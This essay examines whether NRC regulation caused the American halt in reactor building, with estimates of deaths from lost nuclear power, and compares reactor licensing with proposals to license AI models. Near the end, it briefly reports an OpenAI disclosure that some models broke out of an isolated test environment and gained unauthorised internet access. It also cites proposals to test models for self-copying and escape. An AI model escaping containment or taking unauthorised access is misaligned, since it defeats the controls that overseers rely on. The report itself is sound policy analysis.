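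The NRC's rules do not easily explain why most of the utilities that applied in 2007 and 2008 had stopped pursuing reactors by 2011. When they applied, they already knew most of what the NRC would require and still thought the projects worthwhile. Some rules changed in the meantime, but gas prices and demand forecasts changed much more.

The argument about lost suppliers depends on what caused the original halt. If regulation stopped orders in the 1970s, it also destroyed the supply chain and is partly to blame for the trouble at Vogtle. If orders stopped because demand fell, the suppliers would have closed under any regulator. Vogtle is therefore good evidence that a long halt is expensive to reverse, but it doesn't show what caused the halt.

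The combined licences rule out the simplest version of the regulation explanation, in which utilities were waiting to build and the NRC would not let them. A fair test of the version based on cost would need a reactor designed under much lighter rules and a buyer who pays the full price. None of the three plants with 2026 permits will provide that test, because their developers designed them before the NRC rewrote its rules and because the government is sharing the cost.

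## Was the regulator too cautious?

Some of the NRC's caution probably did more harm than good, but nobody has shown that it caused the millions of deaths that some estimates attribute to the halt. It is hard to measure either the accidents that caution prevented or the pollution from coal and gas plants that ran because utilities did not build reactors.

### Why a safety regulator might favour delay

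If a reactor melts down, everyone knows who licensed it. If a utility abandons a reactor and burns coal instead, some people downwind die early, but nobody can identify them, and Congress does not hold the NRC responsible for their deaths. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has good reason to ask for another study.

The neglected harm from delay can be large. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 per cent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. Poberejsky and Gex cite a European estimate of 24.5 early deaths for each terawatt-hour of coal power, so a year's delay causes about 190 early deaths if coal fills the gap. On this measure, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that many expected deaths from accidents over the plant's life. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang 2017) uses 4 deaths per terawatt-hour for gas, which gives about 32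 deaths if gas fills the gap instead.

Elected officials are under the same pressure. Poberejsky and Gex repeat a story that President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, privately called the Three Mile Island accident minor but would not say so publicly because he worried about anti-nuclear members of his party. The story is anecdotal, but his public position did change quickly. In March 1979 he still wanted faster licensing, and by April he was calling nuclear power a "last resort".

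The NRC's mandate also encouraged caution. The agency had no duty to promote nuclear power, and until the 2024 act its mission statement covered safety but not the benefits of electricity.

Applicants also pay for the NRC's time. At the normal rate of about $300 an hour, a 10,000-hour review costs the applicant $3 million and the agency nothing. The 2025 order's claim that the NRC drags out reviews to collect these fees seems doubtful, because shorter reviews would mostly shift the bill to existing licence holders, whose annual fees cover much of the rest of the agency's budget. The hourly fees do, however, give the NRC little reason to finish reviews quickly.

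### Did the NRC behave this way?

Many of the NRC's critics thought it was too lenient. The Kemeny commission said so in 1979, and critics had made the same complaint about the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes a comfortable alliance between utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee that oversaw it. The alliance broke up in the 1970s. Courts gave opponents more ways to challenge reactors, and Congress split up the AEC and then abolished the committee in 1977.

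The licensing record also looks lenient. Benson counts 173 decisions on construction permits, none of them a refusal. Utilities withdrew all the other applications. He also describes a 1979 study in which Linda Cohen reviewed opponents' objections at permit hearings. She found that the hearing boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections and upheld only four major ones.

A count of refusals misses some plants that the regulator stopped. Utilities dropped early plans for reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after Atomic Energy Commission staff indicated that approval was unlikely.

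Objections that failed could still take up a lot of time. Cohen found that, among applications filed in the same year, permits took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned a plant's protection against accidents. She thought the delays came mainly from the staff's own uncertainty about reactor safety, not from opponents manipulating the process, so she warned that streamlining it might be dangerous.

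The NRC approved almost every application, but only after long delays, which helps explain how opponents could call it a rubber stamp while utilities called it an obstacle.

### Did longer reviews make plants safer?

Benson offers the best statistical evidence that they did. Since 1984, all American reactors have had to report the same kinds of safety problem to the NRC, such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of safety systems and radioactive releases above the limit. Benson counted the monthly reports from 115 reactors up to 2020. He compared reactors operating at the same time and adjusted for their age and size, their builders' experience, state politics and type of owner.

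Benson found that reactors whose operating licence took 1 per cent longer to review filed about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. The average review took 21 months for licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 and 82 months for applications filed after it, or 3.9 times as long. Benson's result implies about 42 per cent fewer reports for an increase of that size (3.9^−0.4 ≈ 0.58).

Benson concludes that breaking up the old alliance probably made plants safer, as reformers had intended. This does not prove that separating regulation from promotion worked. He studied the length of reviews, not the effect of the 1974 split, and he says clearly that his method cannot establish cause. Reviews could also be long for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. The two Watts Bar reactors in Tennessee, for example, waited exceptionally long because their owner suspended construction. The reports mostly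 concern minor events, so 42 per cent fewer reports does not mean 42 per cent fewer serious accidents.

Some kinds of delay had no visible benefit. There were no fewer reports from reactors with longer construction permit reviews, or from those that state governments had opposed most actively. But state opposition did slow licensing. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of documents a state filed was associated with an operating licence review about 9 per cent longer. Benson suspects that states mostly objected to a plant's location, especially when evacuation looked difficult, and that their technical objections followed from that concern.

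He also found no benefit when a utility had to amend its safety reports more times. This finding is harder to interpret. If the NRC demanded the most amendments from the weakest designs and brought them up to standard, those designs would end up about as safe as the others, and the amendments would look useless even though they had worked.

### How many deaths did the halt cause?

Poberejsky and Gex give the most dramatic answer for the United States. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match the American reactor fleet before the accident. After 1979, the mix represents the American fleet as it would have been without the accident, and they estimate the accident's effect as the difference between the mix and the actual fleet.

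| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US reactors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 |

They conclude that the accident prevented about 200 reactors from being built in the country, and argue that it stopped research that would have made reactors about three times as powerful. With the additional reactors and the higher power, nuclear power would have replaced coal completely by 2002 and gas by 2010. Between 1979 and 2020 the country would have avoided about 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 2.3 million early deaths and $8 trillion to $14 trillion in health costs.

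The claim about larger reactors is the weakest part. Patents for "obtaining energy from radioactive sources" fell sharply after 1979, and Poberejsky and Gex used other nuclear patents to estimate how many there would otherwise have been. They assumed that each additional patent a year goes with about 7 more megawatts per new reactor, which gives reactors of about 4,000 megawatts by 2020. No country has built one half that size. In their own regression, patents for reactors and for nuclear power plants have no significant relationship with reactor size, so it is hard to see why patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources should determine it.

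If reactors stay the same size, the estimate falls to 31 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1.23 million deaths. Those figures still assume that 200 more reactors would have been built, and that the accident was the only reason they weren't.

This second assumption conflicts with the history of reactor orders, which collapsed in 1975. That collapse is hard to detect with the synthetic control. Its figure of 119 American reactors in 1980 is far above the 70 or so that could run, so it apparently includes reactors under construction, which utilities had ordered years earlier. The count would have kept rising for some time after orders stopped, then levelled off at about the time of the accident whether or not the accident mattered.

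Poberejsky and Gex reply that 94 reactors were under construction in 1979, so demand cannot have suddenly disappeared. But utilities had committed to those plants when they expected demand to grow much faster, and they later canceled 42 of them. Poberejsky and Gex also acknowledge that demand was growing too slowly for all the planned reactors and that costs were overrunning before 1979.

The choice of comparison countries is another problem. The comparison excludes Belgium, Spain, Sweden and others that also stopped building, because the accident may have affected them too. That concern is reasonable, but the remaining countries were selected partly because they kept building, so the United States is almost certain to fall behind them.

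The weights in the mix must also add up to much more than one, unlike those in an ordinary average, because no other country has ever had close to 284 reactors. France built 58. The method in effect scales growth in countries such as France and Japan up to American size. French planners stopped ordering reactors when they had too many power stations, and an American fleet three times its present size might well have reached that point sooner.

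Even a correct estimate of the accident's effect would include more than the effect of the NRC's caution, because the accident also frightened the public, state governments and investors. The figure of 1.23 million deaths is better treated as a generous upper limit on the number caused by the NRC's response.

### Are there more cautious estimates?

The number of deaths also depends on how deadly the replaced power was. Poberejsky and Gex assumed 40 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide, derived from a federal estimate for recent pollution rules. The European coal figure they also cite converts to about 24.5, which would reduce 1.23 million deaths to about 750,000.

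Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the Fukushima accident and burned more fossil fuel instead. Poberejsky and Gex cite a study by Kharecha and Sato, who estimated that Japan could have avoided about 23,000 pollution deaths and 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2017. At that rate, only about 10 deaths per million tonnes, burning fossil fuel in place of the 200 missing American reactors would have caused about 320,000 deaths. That estimate is probably too low, because the missing reactors would mostly have replaced coal, much of it burned decades ago in dirtier plants.

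Lang's worldwide estimate is much higher. Using reactor costs collected by Lovering and colleagues, he found that, until the late 1960s, costs in the seven countries combined had fallen by 24 per cent each time global capacity doubled. American costs then began to rise, followed by those in Europe, Canada and most of Asia. Lang asked what would have happened if the early progress had continued. In his lower scenario, the world would have added 30,000 megawatts of reactors every year from 1985. In the higher one, construction would have kept accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976, avoiding up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2015.

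Lang's projection puts the cost of American reactors at an implausible $349 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, about a third of what they cost in the 1960s. Few technologies improve at their early rate for half a century, and some of the early price cuts may not have been real savings, since manufacturers sold the first turnkey plants at a loss. Lang also assumed 60 deaths per terawatt-hour of coal, more than twice the European figure. He deliberately did not investigate why progress stopped, so his estimate can't show how much of the loss was due to regulators. The NRC also had no authority over most of the reactors involved.

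These weaknesses greatly reduce the estimates, but not to a trivial number of deaths. If, purely for illustration, the NRC's caution was responsible for a tenth of the 200 missing reactors, the death rates from Japan and from Poberejsky and Gex would still imply roughly 32,000 to 123,000 early deaths.

The NRC's caution could have been worth that much harm only if it prevented very serious accidents. Poberejsky and Gex report that Fukushima led to 2,313 deaths among evacuees, none of them from radiation, and that a United Nations committee expects no noticeable rise in radiation illness among the public. To break even, the NRC would need to have prevented between 14 and 53 accidents like Fukushima.

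However, a serious accident can also shut down reactors that were not involved. In Japan, replacing nuclear power led to the 23,000 pollution deaths, and another study attributes about 4,500 deaths from cold to higher electricity prices. If these are included, each accident causes about 30,000 deaths, and the NRC would need to have prevented only one to four accidents. Japan's shutdown was arguably too cautious itself, but an American regulator had to consider how the public would react, and a second meltdown soon after Three Mile Island could have closed plants across the country.

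### How much safer did American plants become?

American reactors became much safer and more reliable after 1979. In the mid-1980s the typical reactor filed about five safety reports a month, and since 2001 it has filed about one every three months. Benson found that the same reactors filed 97 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. The NRC changed the reporting rules in 2001, but most of the decline had happened by then.

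Reliability improved at the same time. Poberejsky and Gex report that reactors produced about 60 per cent of their maximum possible output until 1985, 90 per cent by 2000 and 93 per cent recently. For today's fleet, the rise from 60 to 93 per cent adds about as much electricity as 35 more large reactors would.

In *Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Energy Demand While Combating Global Warming*, Andersen (2026) argues that the NRC's design and licensing rules have made an accident like Chernobyl or Fukushima impossible or nearly impossible in the United States. He is a law professor and former general counsel of a federal nuclear safety board.

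The industry can claim some of the credit too. After Three Mile Island, utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to examine how each plant is run and presses weak performers to improve. Nobody seems to have measured INPO's contribution separately, which would be difficult because INPO and the NRC's post-accident requirements arrived at nearly the same time and both covered every reactor.

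Owners also had a financial reason to fix reactors that kept shutting down unexpectedly, since such reactors are both less safe and less profitable. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold reactors to companies that earned money only when the plants ran. Benson found that reactors no longer owned by a traditional utility filed about a sixth fewer safety reports, although he does not claim that the change of ownership caused this.

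The credit is therefore hard to divide, but the timing suggests that strict licensing of new plants deserves a fairly small part of it. Benson found no sign that newer reactors were safer than older ones. Individual reactors improved long after most of them were licensed, so the improvement must have come mainly from better operation, maintenance and supervision. The NRC could have demanded all of that from running plants while approving new ones more quickly.

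### Is faster licensing weakening the NRC's independence?

The White House now has much more control over the NRC than before 2025. President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, after Hanson spoke about the importance of the agency's independence. ProPublica reports that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. It also obtained records of a meeting at which an official, later the Department of Energy's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told people to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do". *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House also reviews all the NRC's draft rules.

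Commissioners' legal protection has also weakened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics think presidents could use the ruling against the NRC. *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (Rowell and Mathews, The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that the agency has already lost its independence. Rowell and Mathews don't expect the court to make an exception for the NRC, as it might for the Federal Reserve, because the NRC is only 51 years old and has no roots in the country's founding era.

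The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, disagrees. In April 2026 he told Congress that his agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026, *'Not under attack'*). Two months later he said the NRC shared the administration's aim of licensing reactors faster but was not compromising on safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an essay by Stein for the Breakthrough Institute, argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem.

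Nieh and Stein have a point about speed. A regulator can review applications quickly and still make its own decisions, and elected officials may reasonably set deadlines. Hanson's firing is more worrying than the deadlines, because it gives the remaining commissioners a personal reason to agree with the president when safety and speed conflict. The AEC's attempt to keep its emergency cooling tests quiet shows what can happen when a regulator also feels responsible for the industry's success.

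The agency is also attempting more with fewer people. GAO found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Those who left in 2025 included the top staff official, the general counsel and many senior technical experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. The 2024 act let the NRC hire more quickly and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used these powers only to give bonuses to 18 people.

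The NRC is rewriting its rules. In July 2026 it proposed replacing the ALARA principle with fixed thresholds for radiation doses. In October it made reusing safety data from the Energy and Defense departments easier for applicants, a change that had worried some lawmakers, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. A bill in Congress would also limit independent reviews of new reactors, according to Patteson (2026) in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*.

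Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, questioned the rewrite in a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They counted 27 sets of rule changes and asked whether anyone had examined their combined effect on safety. They also asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had dropped. The second question is useful for both sides, because the agency rarely withdrew rules in the past and could now make the opposite mistake of never restoring one.

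Some people in the industry are worried too. Nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials told Axios (2025) that the public could lose confidence if it thought politics was overriding expertise. Participants in a February 2026 discussion at Columbia University reached a similar conclusion and suggested that INPO and the industry's trade association could speak up for a strong regulator (Center on Global Energy Policy, *The importance of an independent nuclear safety regulator*). Reactor owners have good reason to care, because an accident at one company's plant could close everyone else's.

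It is too early to know whether any of this has made reactors less safe. The quick reviews of 2026 were for construction permits, and Benson found no link between how long construction-permit reviews took and later safety. His result would be more worrying if the NRC also rushed the operating licences those plants still need.

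## How alike are licensing a reactor and licensing an AI model?

Most of the conditions that stopped American reactor building are missing from AI. Developers build models quickly, investors are eager to fund them, and software crosses borders easily. The main reason AI licensing might still stall is that, while engineers can measure radiation, nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. A cautious regulator could therefore always find a reason to ask for more evidence.

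People who cite reactors in debates about AI rarely compare these features. They usually assume one explanation of the halt, often without stating it, and apply it to AI.

### Who wants to license AI like reactors?

The best-known proposal came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee (*Transcript*, Hendrix 2023). He said he would create an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. The agency would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman wanted this mainly for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), rather than for the models of 2023.

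Senator Lindsey Graham brought up the NRC. He said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, because a commission licenses plants and governs their construction. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman agreed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, preferred the Food and Drug Administration's model, under which a company must show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that the country needed a new agency.

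Graham also called nuclear power a possible solution to climate change, so he evidently thought the industry could grow under strict licensing. At the time, none of the 14 reactors the NRC had licensed since 2012 had opened.

Altman has since changed his emphasis. In May 2025 he told senators that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and treaties, but in a newer group, researchers treat the NRC as a possible blueprint for AI regulation. Several of these researchers want a single outside body with a clear mandate. Some also want developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, an approach called "affirmative safety". None of the lessons Hatz reports from this group concerns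 the halt in reactor building.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws a lesson that doesn't depend on licensing. It cites Decker and Rauhut's finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on their management as well as their compliance with the rules.

*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, The National Interest, 2025) credits the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 with giving companies one clear federal regulator, and so with helping the United States to lead in nuclear technology. That regulator was the AEC, which also had a duty to promote the industry. A government that copied it for AI would get a very different agency from the NRC, and probably a more lenient one.

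Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI developers lack the safety practices expected of nuclear engineers. In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, she and Guerra object to governments loosening reactor safety rules to power data centres. Their argument does not depend on what caused the halt, because strict rules could be worth having even if they reduced reactor orders.

### Who cites the NRC as a warning?

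The investor Marc Andreessen holds the strongest version of the regulation explanation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claims that the precautionary principle was invented to prevent the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. The principle is roughly that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. He also claims that slowing AI "will cost lives". In *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation published by his investment firm, a16z, he said that President Nixon planned 1,000 reactors but also created the NRC, which guaranteed that nobody would build them. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI under existing laws, not the technology itself. A drug designed by AI, for example, would still need the usual approval.

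Andreessen's history is weak. American utilities had ordered only 251 reactors by the end of 1978, and even at the peak rate of 41 a year, ordering 1,000 would have taken 24 years. The NRC, which Nixon wanted partly to speed up licensing, also approved the construction of dozens of reactors in its first five years. His argument would be easier to defend if he said only that safety rules made reactors more expensive. Techdirt's *DOGE Goes Nuclear* also reports that he has invested in nuclear energy, which gives him a financial interest in the subject.

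One can accept much of this history and still reject Andreessen's conclusion. The newsletter Slow Boring agrees that activists pushed the regulatory burden so high that reactors became uneconomic. But it also argues that nuclear fission can be dangerous, and that some sweeping claims by technology's defenders don't survive scrutiny.

The economist John Quiggin (2023) wrote in reply to the manifesto that the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as its total nuclear capacity. He credits markets and falling costs, which fits the cost-and-demand explanation. But cheap solar power arrived decades after American reactor orders collapsed, so it can help explain only why orders didn't recover.

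Others blame the halt on the public's reaction to accidents. *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the national security think tank CNAS, warns that one large AI disaster could do to AI what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. It cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. On this view, early safety work protects the industry. The warning is reasonable, but American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, so the public's reaction to the accident cannot have caused that collapse.

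### Who fears that AI could stop for good?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but in November 2023 he told UnHerd that he had also begun to worry that AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, and that governments might ban it permanently. He called this a "permafrost", and thought it unlikely but more likely than it had been a year earlier.

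In a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent even without hostility to AI. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each group would gain from waiting a few more decades for a safer launch. By then, a new group is in charge and has its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries more if one developer dominates or an international body has broad discretion over timing.

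Neither argument relies on what happened to reactors. But the fear of stigma resembles the account that attributes the licensing halt to an accident and the backlash against it, and the repeated postponement is like that of a safety official who always has a reason to order another study.

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and banning superintelligence altogether. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of voters in one poll agreed. The closest reactor precedent is California's 1976 law, which barred new plants until there was a solution for nuclear waste. The length of such a halt depends on how hard its condition is to meet.

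### How do the two cases compare?

| Feature | Reactors in the 1970s | Advanced AI models | Is one regulator more likely to halt AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent before final approval | Most of the plant's cost | Most of the training cost | Similar |
| Time for rules to change during the project | About nine years | Much shorter | Less likely |
| Demand | Growth fell by more than half | Investors expect rapid growth | Less likely |
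| Buyers and builders | Dozens of utilities | A few leading developers, many customers | More likely by refusal, less likely by deterrence |
| Physical site | One site for decades | Data centres in many possible places | Less likely |
| Copying or moving abroad | A plant cannot move | Easy to copy once public | Less likely |
| Measuring the hazard | Difficult, but with agreed units | No agreed measure | More likely |

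These features don't count equally. Demand and construction time did a great deal to decide the reactor outcome, and both favour AI.

### What would a late refusal cost?

An authority that rules on deployment would act at the same stage as the NRC's operating licence, after the applicant had spent most of the money. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours requiring a safety case before development begins. That would make an expensive late refusal less likely, but the regulator would be judging a model that did not yet exist. Bostrom argues that extra time probably improves safety most after a system exists and before its general release. If so, a review is most useful when delay is most expensive. Reactor regulators faced the same problem and split the decision into a construction permit and an operating licence.

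Delay could cost an AI developer proportionally more than it cost a reactor's owner. At the 10 per cent interest rate used earlier, six idle months add about 5 per cent to the money tied up in a plant that may run for 40 years. If a model can earn money for only a year before something better replaces it, a six-month wait could cost its developer half of those earnings.

That loss occurs only if rivals don't have to wait. If every developer faces the same delay, each model still gets its year on the market, only later. The danger comes from competitors the authority can't regulate. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead and that any lead is only a few months, so even a short review could make a developer fall behind.

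An outright refusal might do less damage to an AI developer than to a reactor's owner. Shoreham's owner could not use its reactor for anything else, but an AI developer can use the same chips to train another model. Depending on how the law defines deployment, the developer might also be free to use the refused model inside the company.

### Would the rules change halfway through?

Between 1971 and 1978 the AEC and NRC added about 17 regulatory guides a year. At that rate, a utility that took nine years to build a plant would have faced more than 150 new guides before it finished, while a developer that took one year to build a model would face about 17.

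Nuclear projects move much more slowly than AI development. They often take ten to twenty years, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had tested GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, for well over six months after training it, which he offered as evidence of unusual care.

AI rules may need to change faster than reactor rules did because the technology changes faster. But they would have to change about nine times as fast to disrupt each project as often, and most changes should cost less to comply with. A developer can often add a filter or better monitoring to a finished model, whereas reactor builders had to move pipes and cut through beams. The exception would be a new rule about training, because the developer might have to train the model again from the start.

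### Could demand for AI collapse too?

AI companies and their shareholders would have a great deal to lose from a halt in licensing, and would press any authority to approve new models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and calls the construction boom the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Utilities, by contrast, had lost investors' confidence by 1980 and had little reason to fight for permission to build more reactors.

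However, these figures reflect investors' expectations, which can change quickly. Utilities were also confident until shortly before reactor orders collapsed in 1975. That was the NRC's first year, which is one reason the agency is easy to blame for the collapse. If an AI investment boom ended soon after a licensing authority opened, people could blame the authority too.

A deliberate halt would be easier in AI because there are few leading developers. One authority could stop them by refusing a handful of applications, and the US government was already influencing some model releases in 2026. But the NRC never had to refuse applications to bring about the nuclear halt, because dozens of utilities separately decided not to buy reactors. No state commission has to certify that the public needs a new AI model, and no single customer can cancel one.

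### Could developers go elsewhere?

A reactor's fixed site gave local governments power over it, as Suffolk County showed at Shoreham. Local governments can also block a data centre, but the developer can run the same model in a different one.

A national authority could get more control by regulating hardware. Hatz describes a proposal by Sastry and colleagues to govern advanced chips roughly as governments control uranium, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Nuclear technology also has no direct parallel to the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after which other people can copy and run the model.

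A halt in one country could therefore stop its companies without stopping its citizens from using AI. CNAS counts at least seven Chinese developers of advanced systems, and Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear China would take the lead if only the US slowed down.

A reader of the newsletter Roots of Progress applied similar reasoning to reactors, asking why companies didn't build cheap plants just across the Mexican border and sell the power to Americans if the NRC had been the main obstacle. The lack of such plants is weak evidence that something else was the main obstacle, because a plant in Mexico would have needed Mexican approval, new transmission lines and an American utility willing to depend on it for decades. An AI company abroad needs much less to reach American customers.

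Strict rules can also spread to other countries. Gordon MacKerron, quoted in the same discussion, argued in 1992 that American safety rules had shaped reactor designs around the world because other countries found it hard to defend lower standards. If American AI rules spread too, developers would have fewer places to go to avoid them. Bostrom thinks, for the same reason, that a tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent.

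### Can anyone measure the hazard?

Reactor regulators had units for radiation and a rough idea of what a given dose does to people, but they could not learn the chance of a rare accident from experience alone. Suppose an authority requires each reactor's yearly chance of a catastrophe to be below 1 in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe (3 ÷ 0.0001), or 300 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

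Engineers get around this by estimating how often pumps, valves and pipes fail and then combining the results. Even this method was controversial, as the dispute over Rasmussen's 1975 study showed. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model. Hatz lists obstacles to copying nuclear regulation, including disagreement about the risks, unclear safety goals and models whose workings are hard to inspect. Bostrom also doubts that a government could easily write safety criteria that are both sensible and precise enough.

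A halt is more likely if developers have to prove that their models are safe, as supporters of affirmative safety propose, because they cannot meet a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. But uncertainty had a different effect in the early years of nuclear power, when the AEC let construction begin before it had settled every safety question. An AI authority under pressure from investors might do the same, approving models quickly and then requiring backfits.

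The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology, like AI, did not come with a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. Governments and experts negotiated one over many years. AI developers have at least started to identify what to test for. Altman suggested in 2023 that an agency should check whether a model can escape onto other computers, and in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet. A regulator could test for that behaviour but would still have to decide how small the chance of an escape must be before a company may release the model.

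## What would each explanation predict for a single AI licensing authority?

If safety regulation caused the reactor halt, a single AI licensing authority could stop deployment for decades without refusing anyone a license. If weak demand and high costs caused the halt, it would probably slow AI but not stop it. Both predictions are inferences from one industry. The United States has never had an AI licensing authority against which to test them, although its government controlled the release of several models in 2026.

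### What if regulation caused the halt?

The most likely route to a halt would start with an incident. Suppose a licensed model helps someone attack a power grid. The authority stops approving models while it works out new rules, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island. The NRC took about 27 months to let permit reviews resume, and then only against a draft rule. Developers with finished models would earn nothing from them in the meantime, and some would withdraw their applications. Others would see that the rules can change after they have spent their money, and decide not to train an expensive model. Within a few years the authority might have no applications left.

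AI licensing might halt even without an incident. Rules for reactors had been tightening for years before the 1979 accident, so a steady flow of smaller requirements could also bring licensing to a halt, but more slowly.

If this prediction is right, an agency with ordinary powers could hold AI back without Congress passing a ban. That should reassure people who want a dangerous technology held back, but it should worry anyone who expects large benefits from AI, because a country could lose them without anybody deciding to give them up.

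This is less reassuring than it looks, though, because a halt of this kind filters projects by profit rather than danger. Utilities dropped the reactors that looked like bad investments, which were not necessarily the least safe ones. An AI authority that worked the same way would stop a harmless model with a small market before a dangerous one that millions of people would pay for.

### What if cost and demand caused it?

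In that case the reactor record contains no example of a regulator holding back a product that customers badly wanted. The closest case is the period after Three Mile Island, when the NRC still licensed dozens of plants whose owners wanted them, despite about 180 new requirements. Many of those plants opened late and over budget. AI developers with customers waiting would presumably also keep applying despite long reviews and expensive tests.

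People who fear losing the benefits of AI could then be fairly relaxed about licensing, since it would delay those benefits by months rather than decades. People who want AI held back could not rely on the authority's existence alone. The authority would have to repeatedly refuse models outright while investors, customers and elected officials pressed it to approve them. The NRC had little practice at this, and its best-documented refusal, at Byron, lasted nine months.

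### What if it took both?

The reactor evidence fits a combination of the two explanations better than either alone. In the combined explanation, regulation stops a technology that is already barely profitable.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a utility in 1972 expects a reactor to be worth twice its planned cost. Slower growth in demand then cuts its value by 35 per cent, to 1.3 times the planned cost, and the reactor is still worth building. New rules raise the cost by 60 per cent, as in the earlier example of rework. The utility would now pay 1.6 for something worth 1.3, so it drops the project. (Without general inflation, the same rework raised the cost by 38 per cent, which would also have been enough.)

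If demand had held up, the reactor would have been worth 2 and cost 1.6, and the utility would have built it. Regulation or weaker demand alone would have left a profit, but together they led to a loss. Someone who blames regulation and someone who blames demand can therefore both be right that the utility would have built the reactor without the cause they name.

The example also suggests why utilities finished so many reactors under the new rules. Once this utility has spent 0.3 of the 1.6, or about 19 per cent of the final cost, finishing the plant costs no more than the plant is worth. This roughly matches the record from 1980 to 1982, when utilities abandoned 18 reactors during construction, all of them less than a third complete. Utilities later gave up a few plants that were much closer to completion, such as Zimmer in Ohio, so the example does not fit every case.

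Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and expects it to earn $10 billion, after running costs, in the one year before a better model replaces it. A smaller developer also expects its model to last one year, but to earn only 1.3 times its cost. The table shows each project's value divided by its cost, and a project with a ratio below 1 loses money.

| | Reactor | Leading developer's model | Smaller developer's model |
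|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1.30 | 10.0 | 1.30 |
| Cost rises by 60 per cent | 0.81 | 6.3 | 0.81 |
| One-in-four chance of refusal once the money is spent | 0.98 | 7.5 | 0.98 |
| Three-month wait for approval | 1.27 | 7.5 | 0.98 |
| One-year wait for approval | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

(The reactor's owner pays 10 per cent interest while the finished plant waits. The models earn evenly over the year, and rivals keep selling during the wait.)

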